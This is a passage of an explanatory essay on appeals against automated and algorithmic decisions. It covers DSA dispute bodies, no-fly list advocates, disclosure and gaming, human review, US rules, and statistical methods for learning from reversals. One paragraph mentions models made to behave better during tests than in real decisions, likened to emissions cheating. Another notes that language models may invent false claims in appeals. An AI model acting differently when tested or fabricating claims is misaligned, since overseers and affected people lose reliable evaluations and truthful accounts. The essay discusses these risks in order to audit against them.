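Platforms do not have to follow a dispute body's rulings, so a default ruling does little for the user if the platform ignores it. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, the Berlin dispute body where Eder and Russo work. TikTok's final treatment of the content matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Fewer than 7% of the people who complained about Meta got what they wanted.

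### Who should pay for an appeal

The dispute bodies are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that this rewards quantity over quality. They draw on experience with a working group of platforms, which have an interest in lower costs, but their point about the evidence behind the law has merit.

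In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec recreated content moderation as a laboratory game. They found that the possibility of an outside appeal made the provider's decisions more accurate. But in the game the outside ruling was binding, and complainants had to pay a substantial fee, which the provider refunded only if the complaint succeeded. The final law made the rulings non-binding and any fee optional and small. Users choose which body hears their dispute, so a body that charges them will lose cases to free competitors. Hungary's body charged about €10 until March 2026 and then dropped the fee. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well the present system works.

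A refundable fee might be reasonable for someone appealing the deletion of a holiday photo, but not for someone whose welfare payments have stopped. It would be better to keep appeals free and charge platforms more when they lose a case or withhold evidence. The extra money should not go to the dispute body, because it would then profit from ruling against the platform.

The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, by outside researchers, concluded in November 2026 that the system is operational but depends on cooperation between platforms and dispute bodies. It lists fees, the exchange of case information and the implementation of rulings among the main problems. On 4 December the Commission invited comments for an evaluation of the whole DSA, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*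 (2026).

### Lawyers who can see secret evidence

When a judge has to rely on evidence that the accused person may not see, a lawyer with security clearance can examine it and argue the other side. In some Canadian immigration cases, a special advocate protects the interests of the person shut out of the hearing, but is not formally that person's lawyer. In Canada's no-fly appeals, the court has instead used amici curiae ("friends of the court"), lawyers who help the judge test the government's case.

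Bhagat Singh Brar and Parvkar Singh Dulai could not board flights in Vancouver because they were on Canada's no-fly list (CFJC Today, *Supreme Court will not hear constitutional challenges of Canada’s no-fly regime*, 2025). In December 2018, the government refused to take Brar off the list. The two men's cases, which the Federal Court ruled on in 2022, were the first appeals under the Secure Air Travel Act of 2015.

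Part of the evidence was confidential. According to the Federal Courts Reports, the judge had to decide whether each redaction was justified and give the appellant a summary of the case against him. A Supreme Court of Canada docket lists Gib van Ert and Colin Baxter as the amici curiae.

Both men lost. The Federal Court found that the listing infringed Dulai's right to travel but that the infringement was justified, according to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Singh Brar v. Canada (Minister of Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)* (2024). Stratas (2024), who wrote the appeal judgment, accepted that the minister had reasonable grounds to suspect the men would fly somewhere to commit a terrorism offence. In February 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear their cases. The Court also dismissed a motion to appoint amici, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Parvkar Singh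 Dulai v. Minister of Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness*.

Despite these defeats, the amici's work could have affected how much the men learned. A lawyer who has read the file can argue that a particular passage is safe to disclose, point out where two reports contradict each other, or question the official who vouches for an informant. In *Kashem v. Barr* and in Khalid's case, nobody on the traveller's side could do this.

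The lawyer usually cannot ask the person about that material. Suppose the secret file contains an allegation that a man met a bomb-maker in Toronto on 5 March. His cousin could prove that he was at a wedding in Calgary, but the lawyer is not allowed to ask where he was that day, because the question would reveal the allegation. The lawyer can reduce this problem by taking a detailed account of the man's travels and contacts before reading the file. Even a long interview will miss things, though, because neither of them knows yet what matters. A judge may later allow particular questions, but the government can object that they would expose a source.

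Few people ask why they are on the No Fly List, so a small group of lawyers with security clearances could handle every case, and cost is not a serious obstacle. Where the secret is a credit model, an expert can inspect it after signing a confidentiality agreement.

### Which disclosures help people cheat

Institutions also worry that people will use explanations to cheat. The risk is greatest when the information is general, available in advance and easy to act on. If a benefits agency announces that it investigates anyone who deposits more than $5,000 in cash in a month, a fraudster can avoid investigation by depositing $4,900.

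Showing people the facts in their own file is much safer. If the agency tells a woman that an employer reported paying her $1,300 in March, a fraudster in her position learns only that the agency has found a payment she already knew about. An innocent woman can reply that she started work in March, after her benefits had ended. Michigan could have given people this information without weakening its fraud controls.

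The effect of disclosing criteria also depends on whether people can meet them without improving. A bank encourages people to repay on time by revealing that it rewards punctual repayment. But if an employer reveals that its software rewards certain words in a CV, applicants will mostly add those words rather than become better qualified.

Like Huang and Grote, Stewart would let people who have received an adverse decision test the system with changed details, but only about 50 times each. Stewart argues that this is too few tests to reconstruct a complex model. That is probably right, but people can cheat without reconstructing the whole model. Someone can locate a single cutoff to within 1% of the possible range in seven tests, by halving the range each time, so 50 tests are enough to find seven cutoffs. Several people could also share their results.

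For fraud detection and national security, Stewart would therefore allow testing only through licensed representatives. This restriction seems necessary for fraud but much less so for loans or jobs, where applicants have to supply verifiable evidence. Institutions can cheat too, by making the model behave better during tests than in real decisions. Stewart compares this to cheating in car emissions tests and suggests unannounced audits.

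Some people also abuse the appeals process. Under the DSA, platforms can suspend people who repeatedly file baseless complaints. They did so about 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, and YouTube accounted for 1.52 million of those suspensions. YouTube also reversed unusually few decisions. It may receive many baseless complaints or dismiss valid ones too quickly, but the totals don't show which. An outside auditor could find out by examining a random sample of the complaints behind the suspensions.

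### Whether human reviewers correct the machine

Human review caught the false gun alert in Maryland but missed many wrong fraud findings in Michigan. The Maryland staff could judge the image themselves, whereas Michigan's investigators used the same logic trees as the computer. A reviewer who sees only the computer's conclusion, or must apply its rules, can do little more than confirm it. Reviewers should therefore see the original evidence and form a view before they see the computer's conclusion. They also need to be able to get missing records, and managers should not judge them by how often they agree with the software.

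In the DSA figures, platforms' own reviewers reversed 39% of the decisions they reconsidered, which suggests that people can find an institution's mistakes while working for it. Outside reviewers overturned a larger share, but they saw different and far fewer cases, so the gap does not measure the effect of independence from the platform.

Before it rules on a case in the Berlin procedure, User Rights sends the platform the user's explanation and invites it to reconsider. Platforms corrected the decision at this point, without an outside ruling, in 35.8% of completed cases, although the rate was above half at one platform and around 2% at another. Either the new explanation helped, or the platform's staff reviewed the case more carefully because an outsider was watching. The Screening Center's policy of quickly reviewing the listings of people who sue may produce a similar effect.

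An independent reviewer is of little use without information and authority. Appeals Centre Europe is independent, but it had to decide most of its cases without seeing the content, and User Rights can recommend a correction that Meta then ignores. The police officer in Dillon's case had the authority to investigate further but was not independent, because he was reviewing his own suspicion.

Human review can even protect a bad system, because institutions sometimes blame a human operator to defend the technology, as Pi and colleagues note. Detroit's police chief, for example, attributed Porcha Woodruff's arrest to "poor investigative work". He may well have been right, but if the software keeps producing convincing wrong matches and officers have little time to check them, replacing one officer will not prevent more wrongful arrests.

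An institution can test its reviewers by secretly adding cases whose correct answers it knows. If it adds 100 wrong decisions and the reviewers catch 40, their approval is weak evidence that a decision is right. The added cases need to resemble real mistakes, because reviewers may catch obvious errors and still miss subtle ones.

### AI that writes or decides appeals

People can now use AI to write their appeals, which could help those who, like most of the welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, cannot write effectively. But a language model cannot detect what is troubling the official deciding the appeal, and it may generate false claims that damage an honest person's case.

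AI also makes it easy to send thousands of baseless appeals, as the credit bureaus complain. An institution that rejects letters because they look machine-written will also reject appeals from people who needed help writing them. It would do better to ask each person for a specific fact or document that it can check, and to help those who cannot provide one.

Using AI to decide appeals is riskier, because a second model trained on the same data as the first may repeat its mistakes and make them look confirmed. AI could still save time if the institution lets it grant appeals but not refuse them. For example, software could compare payslips with an averaged income and cancel a debt when they plainly disagree. If it settled 300 of 1,000 appeals this way, human reviewers would have more time for the remaining 700.

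This arrangement gives cheats a reason to submit forged payslips, so staff would still have to check a sample. It is suitable only where wrongly granting an appeal costs a tolerable amount of money. Removing a person from the No Fly List, for example, should require a human decision.

A faster answer may also fail to persuade people that the process was fair. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people accept decisions more readily when they can get an impartial review by a set date, with an explanation and a remedy. Abiri draws on research about how people view authorities in general, which leaves open how far they would accept a machine as the impartial reviewer.

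### Current US rules

The main federal rule is M-25-21, a memo that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems, train the staff who use them and, where appropriate, give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal. They had a year to comply, and officials can grant waivers.

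M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memo, M-24-10, which Abiri cites for its requirements on notice, human consideration and remedies. M-25-21 keeps the appeal provision, but its list of minimum practices does not separately require agencies to notify each person who receives an adverse decision. This gap is serious because people are unlikely to appeal against a system they do not know about. The memo also sets no deadline for deciding appeals and does not generally require agencies to suspend the harm while an appeal is pending.

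It would not cover most of the people in the eight cases. It does not bind states, local police, insurers or credit bureaus, and it excludes national security systems. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a federal version of MiDAS would not count as AI.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering companies that use AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. As passed, it required a company to give people the main reasons for an adverse decision, let them correct wrong personal data, and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so a person whose appeal failed could not sue under it.

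In 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, which gave them time to consider changes, so the current text may differ from the 2024 version. The 2024 version would have given a rejected loan applicant much of what she needs to challenge wrong data, including a human reviewer, but it did not require the company to hold the loan open while she appealed.

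## How appeals can improve the classifier

A successful appeal normally corrects one decision. The Australian tribunal's rulings on Robodebt helped only the people who had appealed, although the department could have used them to repair the whole scheme. Appeals are a good way to learn why a system makes mistakes but a poor way to estimate how many it makes, because the people who appeal are seldom typical of everyone it has classified.

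### From a reversal to a repair

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to accuse people of fraud, and its reviewers reverse 200 accusations in six months. The agency could learn from them in five steps:

1. Reviewers record why each accusation was wrong, choosing from a fixed list of reasons and adding a short explanation.
2. Staff sort the reasons by source of error. They might find that 120 accusations came from averaged wages, 30 from another person's records and 20 from outdated ones. In the remaining 30 cases the claimant supplied new evidence, so the software may have handled the original file correctly.
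3. The agency fixes each fault where it arises. It drops the averaging rule, adds birth dates to the matching rule and replaces the outdated records. With a machine-learning model, it might also have to move the threshold or retrain the model.
4. Staff find every other accusation that relied on averaging and recheck it, whether or not anyone appealed.
5. Before releasing the new version, the agency runs it on old cases whose correct answers it knows, including real frauds. A rule that requires matching birth dates will clear many innocent people, but it could miss a fraudster whose birth date a clerk mistyped.

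The fourth step can help far more people than the appeals themselves. When Michigan rechecked fraud findings that nobody had appealed, it reversed about 44,000 of them.

Testing a correction is harder with machine learning. A change to a fixed rule affects only the cases that the rule covers, but retraining a model can change the scores of people whom the original fault did not affect. The agency therefore has to test the new model on a much wider range of cases.

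A language model that looks up past cases before deciding a new one can also repeat an old mistake without retraining. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested this by giving a model a past case and switching its recorded outcome between "approve" and "deny" while keeping the facts the same. In 72 test cases drawn at random from outside a borderline group, the "approve" label raised the approval rate by about four percentage points compared with "deny". The plausible range is 0.4 to 8.3 points, so the effect may be very small. Still, an agency that uses such a system should correct the archived decision as well as the person's current status.

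### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Let *e* be the share of flagged people whom the system flagged wrongly. Let *a_w* be the share of wrongly flagged people who appeal, and *a_r* the share of rightly flagged people who do. If the reviewers never make a mistake, the reversal rate is

*e* · *a_w* / (*e* · *a_w* + (1 − *e*) · *a_r*)

The top line counts the wrongly flagged people who appeal, and the bottom line counts everyone who appeals.

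Suppose a system flags 1,200 people, 200 of them wrongly. If 20% of the wrongly flagged people and 1% of the other 1,000 appeal, there are 40 appeals from the first group and 10 from the second. Reviewers reverse the 40 wrong decisions, so the reversal rate is 80%, although only about 17% of the flags were wrong. If both groups were equally likely to appeal, a reversal rate of 80% would mean that 80% of the flags were wrong. The insurers' reversal rate of about 80% in Medicare Advantage is compatible with either error rate.

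Knowing how many people appealed helps surprisingly little in estimating the error rate. In the example, the appeals showed that 40 people were wrongly flagged and 10 were rightly flagged. Nobody has checked the other 1,150, so an outsider can tell only that the error rate is between 3% and 99%.

According to GAO's figures, 97 of the 268 US persons on the terrorist watchlist who sought redress (36%) came off the list or moved to a less restrictive part of it. Those 97 are only 1.6% of the roughly 6,000 Americans listed, and the 171 whose status did not change are another 3%. The redress process has not tested the other listings, so the share of all listings that would fail a review could be close to 2% or much higher.

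Even the 1.6% is a rough minimum. The two counts come from different dates and may not cover exactly the same group. Some of the removals may also reflect changed circumstances rather than mistakes.

### Errors that nobody appeals

A fraudster whom the software clears has no reason to appeal. If the agency retrains its model on appeals alone, labels will change only from "fraud" to "not fraud", and the model will tend to flag fewer people each time. That is an improvement if the system was accusing too many people, but the agency cannot tell from appeals when to stop reducing the number it flags.

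Platforms covered by the EU's Digital Services Act receive appeals about posts they left up as well as posts they took down. Using both kinds of appeal to improve a classifier makes it less likely to become steadily laxer.

Appeals also overrepresent people who have a lawyer, speak the language well or have time to gather documents. Suppose people with advisers mostly challenge mistakes in calculating self-employed income, while people without advisers rarely challenge anything. An agency that fixes the most frequently appealed mistakes will then make its system more accurate for the people who already had help.

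### The selective labels problem

In machine learning, a label is the outcome a model tries to predict, such as whether a borrower repays. An institution often sees the outcome only for the people it accepted, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes it as a loop. A bank adopts a model, and applicants may change their behaviour in response. The bank scores each applicant and lends to those above a threshold. It finds out who repays only among those borrowers, so the current model determines what data the bank will have to build the next one.

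Bail decisions create the same gap, because a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Doctors likewise learn the final diagnosis only for patients they send for the definitive test.

Suppose a bank accepts 800 of 1,000 applicants, and 720 of the 800 repay. Its decisions were correct for 90% of the people it accepted. If 20 of the 200 people it refused would have repaid, its decisions were also correct for 90% of all applicants, but if 160 would have repaid, that figure falls to 76%. The bank's records would be the same in both cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research finding that testing credit models on approved applicants systematically misrepresents their accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

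When a bank reverses a refusal on appeal and makes the loan, it learns whether someone its classifier rejected will repay. It would get a more representative sample by also lending to a few refused applicants chosen at random. If it lent €2,000 each to 50 of them, and half repaid nothing while the rest repaid in full, it would lose €50,000, which a large bank could easily afford.

No government would test the No Fly List by letting randomly chosen people on it board aircraft. If a listed person never attacks anyone, officials cannot tell whether he was harmless or the ban stopped him. For a system like this, anyone reviewing a listing can check only whether the evidence justified it.

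### Random audits, weighting and blind review

The most direct way to estimate an error rate is to pick flagged cases at random and investigate them thoroughly. The number needed is about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*², where *p* is the expected error rate and *m* the acceptable margin. For an error rate of 10% and a margin of three percentage points, this is about 384 cases. The estimate will fall within that margin of the true rate in 95% of such samples. The same number is enough whether an agency has flagged 100,000 people or a million, and about 360 would be enough for the 6,000 Americans on the watchlist.

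An audit of the same size is much less useful for finding people whom the system wrongly cleared. If the system wrongly clears one person in 1,000, a random sample of 384 cleared people will probably include none of them. Auditors can sample more of the people who scored just below the threshold, then adjust the results for this oversampling.

Institutions can also adjust appeal data for differences in who appeals. Imagine that an agency flags 1,000 people who have advisers and 4,000 who do not:

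| | Flagged | Appeals | Reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| With an adviser | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Without an adviser | 4,000 | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Total | 5,000 | 600 | 360 | 60% |

The 60% estimate overweights people with advisers, who are a fifth of the people flagged but two-thirds of those who appeal. Counting each advised person's appeal as 2.5 flagged people and each unadvised person's appeal as 20 raises the estimate to 74%.

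Weighting works only if the people who appeal in each group resemble those who do not. Often they don't, because people's decisions to appeal depend partly on whether they know they cheated, which the agency's records do not show. Weighting can therefore correct for advisers, age or region, but not for this knowledge, which is the main reason reversal rates mislead. A random audit can correct for it, because the auditors see how many of the wrongly flagged people in their sample had appealed.

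Auditors make mistakes too, and these matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 flags are wrong, and the auditors misjudge 10% of all cases. They will catch 45 of the wrong flags but also reverse 95 that were right. The apparent error rate is 14%, almost three times the true one, and about two-thirds of the reversals are new mistakes. An agency that knows how often its auditors err can correct the estimated rate. Here it would subtract 10 points from 14% and divide by 0.8, which gives the true 5%.

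An agency can estimate how often its auditors err through blind second review, in which two people judge the same file without seeing the computer's conclusion or each other's. If each is wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in 18% of cases, so the agency can estimate the error rate from the disagreement rate. But if both reviewers follow the same bad guidance, as Michigan's investigators did with their logic trees, they will make the same mistakes and the comparison won't reveal them.

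### A trigger that needs no complaint

In 2007, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General urged the Screening Center to review frequently matched watchlist records before anyone complained. The Center already logged each call from an officer who had stopped a possible match, and the Office suggested programming the log to trigger a full review of any record once it had led to a certain number of stops.

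This is a good design because the person harmed by the error doesn't have to know its cause. If one record has led officers to stop 40 people and 38 of them weren't the listed person, the record probably needs a birth date or a middle name. The review could also reveal that the listed person no longer belongs on the watchlist. It would miss a harmless person whose record is accurate and who rarely travels.

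At the time, however, the Center was already finding problems faster than it could fix them. Between November 2006 and March 2007, the number of unresolved problems rose from 177 to 2,514. Only the agencies that had supplied the information could resolve many of these. Triggering more reviews is of little use unless someone has the staff and authority to complete them.

### What Social Security learned from its appeals

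The US Social Security Administration, which stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits in the 1970s, has probably gone furthest in using appeals to improve its decisions. A claimant who loses at the early stages can have a hearing before an administrative law judge, then go to the agency's Appeals Council and finally to a federal court. The Council and the courts can remand a case, which means sending it back for a new decision.

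*A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) recounts how the same reasons for remand kept recurring for years. Council members knew from experience what judges got wrong but had no data to prove it, and sending back one case at a time did not change how judges worked. In 2008 the Council replaced its staff's free-form notes with an electronic form. The form's designers had mapped the agency's policy as a decision tree with about 2,000 possible outcomes, and its questions, eventually more than 500, helped staff find where a decision had departed from the policy.

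The Council then made colour-coded tables showing how often each error occurred in each hearing office or court. If an error was concentrated among a few judges, they probably needed training, and the Council began writing short courses on the roughly 170 types of error it had found. If nearly everybody made the same error, the policy itself was probably unclear. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that the staff made hundreds of changes to the agency's procedural manual.

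Some of the recorded reasons for remand were not errors by the judge. The Social Security Administration's *Top 10 Remand Reasons Cited by the AC on Remands of RRs* lists new evidence that the claimant submitted on appeal as the third most common reason in the 2010 financial year, at 4.7% of all reasons cited. An agency that counted only reversals would have blamed its judges for these cases too.

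The Council also reviewed a random sample of between about 3,700 and 7,100 unappealed decisions each year from 2011 to 2014. Most were awards, which partly made up for the lack of appeals from people who receive benefits by mistake. There was no equivalent check for claimants who were wrongly refused and did not appeal, though the Council hoped to add unappealed denials later.

An earlier attempt looked for errors in only one direction. In 1980, after judges had begun awarding benefits more often, Congress ordered the agency to review their decisions. The agency started with the judges who made the most awards. A judges' association sued, arguing that this interfered with their independence, and the agency dropped the practice. Reviewing generous judges will find wrong awards, but it will rarely find wrong denials by strict ones.

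The results since 2008 are encouraging but hard to interpret. Remands fell from 21.8% of the Council's decisions in 2010 to 14.3% in 2014. Ray, who helped lead the work, and Lubbers attribute the decline to better decisions by judges, but it could also mean that the Council had become less willing to send cases back. Federal court remands are a more independent test. They fell from 49.5% of new court cases in 2010 to 37.2% in 2013, then rose to 47.4% in 2014. That measure compares remands with cases filed in the same year, so a change in filings can distort it.

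Staff later used the data to build Insight, a program that uses fixed rules and machine learning to check draft decisions for about 30 possible problems. For example, it compares an age-related regulation cited in the draft with the claimant's date of birth. Insight does not decide the claim or recommend a remedy. The agency's own studies associate it with better and faster work, but Glaze and colleagues, who include Ray, acknowledge that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy and remands have been limited.

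### A quality score that hid the problems

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over US veterans' benefits, had an even better source of data. From 2003 to 2016 it checked a random 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions, according to Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*. When staff lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it.

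The Board reported that 94% of its decisions in 2018 were accurate. It decided 85,288 cases that year, 62% more than the year before, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*. Ho and colleagues concluded that the accuracy figure was wrong. Ames, one of the researchers, had worked on the reviews and called the figure "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems" (Medical Xpress, *New research finds flaws in veterans*, 2019).

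The Board itself defined what counted as an error, and a narrow definition produces a higher accuracy score even when cases are selected at random. GAO later found that the Board had not fully assessed the causes of its common errors. Social Security's reasons for remand were more useful for improving decisions than a single percentage, because the agency could learn from them what to change.

### Models that learn from appeals and overrides

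Researchers have begun training models on the results of appeals. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) uses decisions by outside reviewers to predict whether a reviewer would overturn an insurer's denial. This differs from predicting whether the denial was correct, because reviewers' decisions can reflect their opinions, biases and financial incentives. The paper acknowledges that its models encode historical bias. If reviewers have wrongly rejected claims for a certain treatment, the model will predict that such claims will fail.

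Letting a model like this decide appeals would be risky, but an insurer could use it to choose which unappealed denials to recheck first. Social Security did something similar with pending claims. Its model estimated which claimants were likely to win, and staff generally handled those claims earlier. The staff did not see the estimates, so the estimates could not prejudice their decisions. The model picked out about 10% of claims as likely awards, when only about 3% normally succeeded in full. It was still useful for ordering the queue because a wrong prediction affected only how long someone waited.

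The record of an appeal is more useful if it shows how the reviewer reached the decision. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) studied AI for deciding appeals in online commerce and analysed 27 test cases, 19 of which reviewers had overturned. The overturned cases involved an average of 4.9 investigative steps, compared with 2.0 in the others. Reviewers may have needed to investigate further to find the mistakes, or they may have documented their work more carefully when they disagreed with a colleague. Either way, a model trained only on the final result would miss what the reviewer checked. The sample is too small to support much beyond this conclusion.

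When staff override the software before it does any harm, the institution gets similar information much sooner. But it can learn from overrides only if staff feel free to make them. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that managers disciplined employees who departed from nH Predict's estimates. If that is true, a low override rate would reflect employees' fear of discipline rather than the quality of the estimates.

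### Why institutions ignore reversals

An institution can lose money by treating a successful appeal as evidence that it wronged other people too. Suppose an agency wrongly collects $2,000 from each of 10,000 people, and 4% of them appeal and win. Refunding those 400 people costs $800,000. If the agency accepts that the same fault affected everyone, it owes $20 million. An insurer also saves money when it treats each successful appeal as an isolated case.

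Good records also create legal risk. A file showing that one faulty rule caused thousands of wrong accusations gives a lawyer the evidence needed for a class action. So managers may prefer not to record the reasons for reversals, or to settle each case before anyone notices a pattern, as the Australian government tried to do with Madeleine Masterton.

One reason not to change a system after every reversal is that the reviewer may have been wrong, or different reviewers may disagree. The US Social Security Administration at first refused to adopt federal appeals courts' rulings as general policy, because the law required it to run a uniform national programme and the courts' interpretations could differ by region. Through large class actions, the courts forced the agency to decide many claims again, and it eventually published a regulation on how it would apply their rulings. Disagreement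 is a reason to seek an authoritative ruling, but it does not justify ignoring complaints.

Penalising every reversal, as proposed for Medicare Advantage insurers, could backfire. Penalising repeated errors from a known cause would be better. A regulator could require an institution to publish its main reasons for reversal, as Social Security does, and the number of unappealed cases it rechecked for each fault. An outside auditor could then check a random sample of those cases.

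Decision-makers also need some protection. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended in 2013 that the Social Security Administration choose cases for review by neutral criteria and not use the selection to evaluate or discipline judges. Otherwise judges would have a reason to hide their mistakes or write decisions that merely look safe.

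### Privacy limits on reusing appeal files

People who appeal hand over bank statements, medical records and accounts of their private lives to clear themselves, not to supply training data. The GDPR generally bars organisations from reusing personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one, and a company that wants to train a new model on appeal files may have trouble showing that training is a compatible purpose.

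Reusing information from appeals can also discourage people from appealing. If travellers on the No Fly List believed that the government would use detailed accounts like Tarhuni's to investigate their friends and relatives, fewer of them would disclose as much, and officials would correct fewer mistakes.

Agencies can do much of this learning without the documents. A benefits agency can discover that averaging causes most of its wrong accusations by storing, without names, only the reason for each reversal, the software version and perhaps the type of claim. It still has to be careful with rare combinations of details, because a record of the only successful appeal in a small town involving a particular illness may identify the person.

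Correcting a record can conflict with learning from it. Judge Alsup's order to purge every reference to Rahinah Ibrahim's mistaken listing protected her, but an agency that deletes every trace of a mistake loses the evidence of how it happened. The agency could keep an anonymous note that an agent had filled in the form incorrectly, and use the note to redesign the form. An anonymous record won't work for mistaken identity, because the TSA has to keep a misidentified traveller's details on its Cleared List to avoid stopping them again. The agency should limit who can see those details and bar their use for anything else.
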